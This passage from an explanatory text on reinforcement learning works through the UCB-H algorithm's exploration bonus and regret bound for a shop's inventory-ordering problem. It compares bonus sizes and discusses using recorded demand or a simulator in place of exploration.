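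Meanwhile, the values learned for Sunday don't affect the estimates for the rest of the week. On the other six days, the target for any order includes a next-day value of 7, plus a bonus. An order that the shop has tried once therefore has an estimate above 7, while untried orders stay at 7. For the whole ten years, the shop repeats the first order it happened to place at each stock level on each day from Monday to Saturday.

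The regret bound gives an even longer time. For the average loss to fall to 5% of the weekly maximum, which is 0.35 or about \$19 a week, the formula is

$$K\approx\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{7^5\times66}{0.35^2}\approx9\text{ million weeks}.$$

This is about 63 million days, or 9 million weeks, whereas ten years is 3,650 days. Including the constants and logarithms from the proof raises it to about 26 billion weeks. A better general-purpose algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because the corresponding lower bound, $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, is about 185,000 weeks before constants, although that bound applies to the hardest problems of this size and the shop isn't one of them.

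The shop can safely use a smaller bonus if it accounts for its own prices. Ten extra units in the morning can't be worth more than the \$40 they would sell for, and storing them for a week can't cost more than \$35, so the next day's values differ by at most \$40 between any two stock levels, or 0.73 on the rescaled reward. Given the morning's stock and order, the day's profit varies by at most \$45, or 0.82. The noise in a target therefore has a range of at most 1.55 instead of 7, and a bonus of $1.55\sqrt{H\iota/n}$ covers it by the same argument as in the original proof.

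| Bonus | First bonus | Visits before a Sunday value can fall | Optimism proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem, $c=1$ | 74 | 678 | yes |
| $\iota=1$, $c=1$ | 19 | 48 | no |
| Range from the shop's prices | 16 | 36 | yes |
| $0.1\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\iota/n}$, with $V_{\max}=7$ | 2.8 | 6 | no |

The table gives the minimum number of visits for a single stock level. The bonus based on prices is slightly smaller than the one with $\iota=1$ and keeps the proof of optimism. The last bonus is the fastest, but Agrawal and colleagues tuned their constant on the test problems. The shop can't do that, because trying one setting would take years. It would have to tune the constant in a simulator and hope that the result carried over.

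But a shop with a good simulator has little use for UCB-H. If it knows the demand distribution, it can work backwards through the 462 entries and find the best policy exactly in a few thousand multiplications. Even without a simulator, it should use the fact that demand doesn't depend on its orders. If it records how many customers asked for the product, including those it couldn't serve, it can calculate from one day's demand what the profit and closing stock would have been for all 66 combinations of stock and order. UCB-H uses that day's demand to update only the combination that occurred.

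Exploration is harder to avoid when an action changes how the environment responds, as a price or a medical treatment may do. The theorem's practical use then depends largely on how quickly episodes are completed. A clinic where each patient counts as one episode may complete a thousand in a year. A network link controller that makes a decision every millisecond could complete 26 billion seven-step episodes in just under six years, but the theorem would apply only if the traffic followed the same probabilities throughout.
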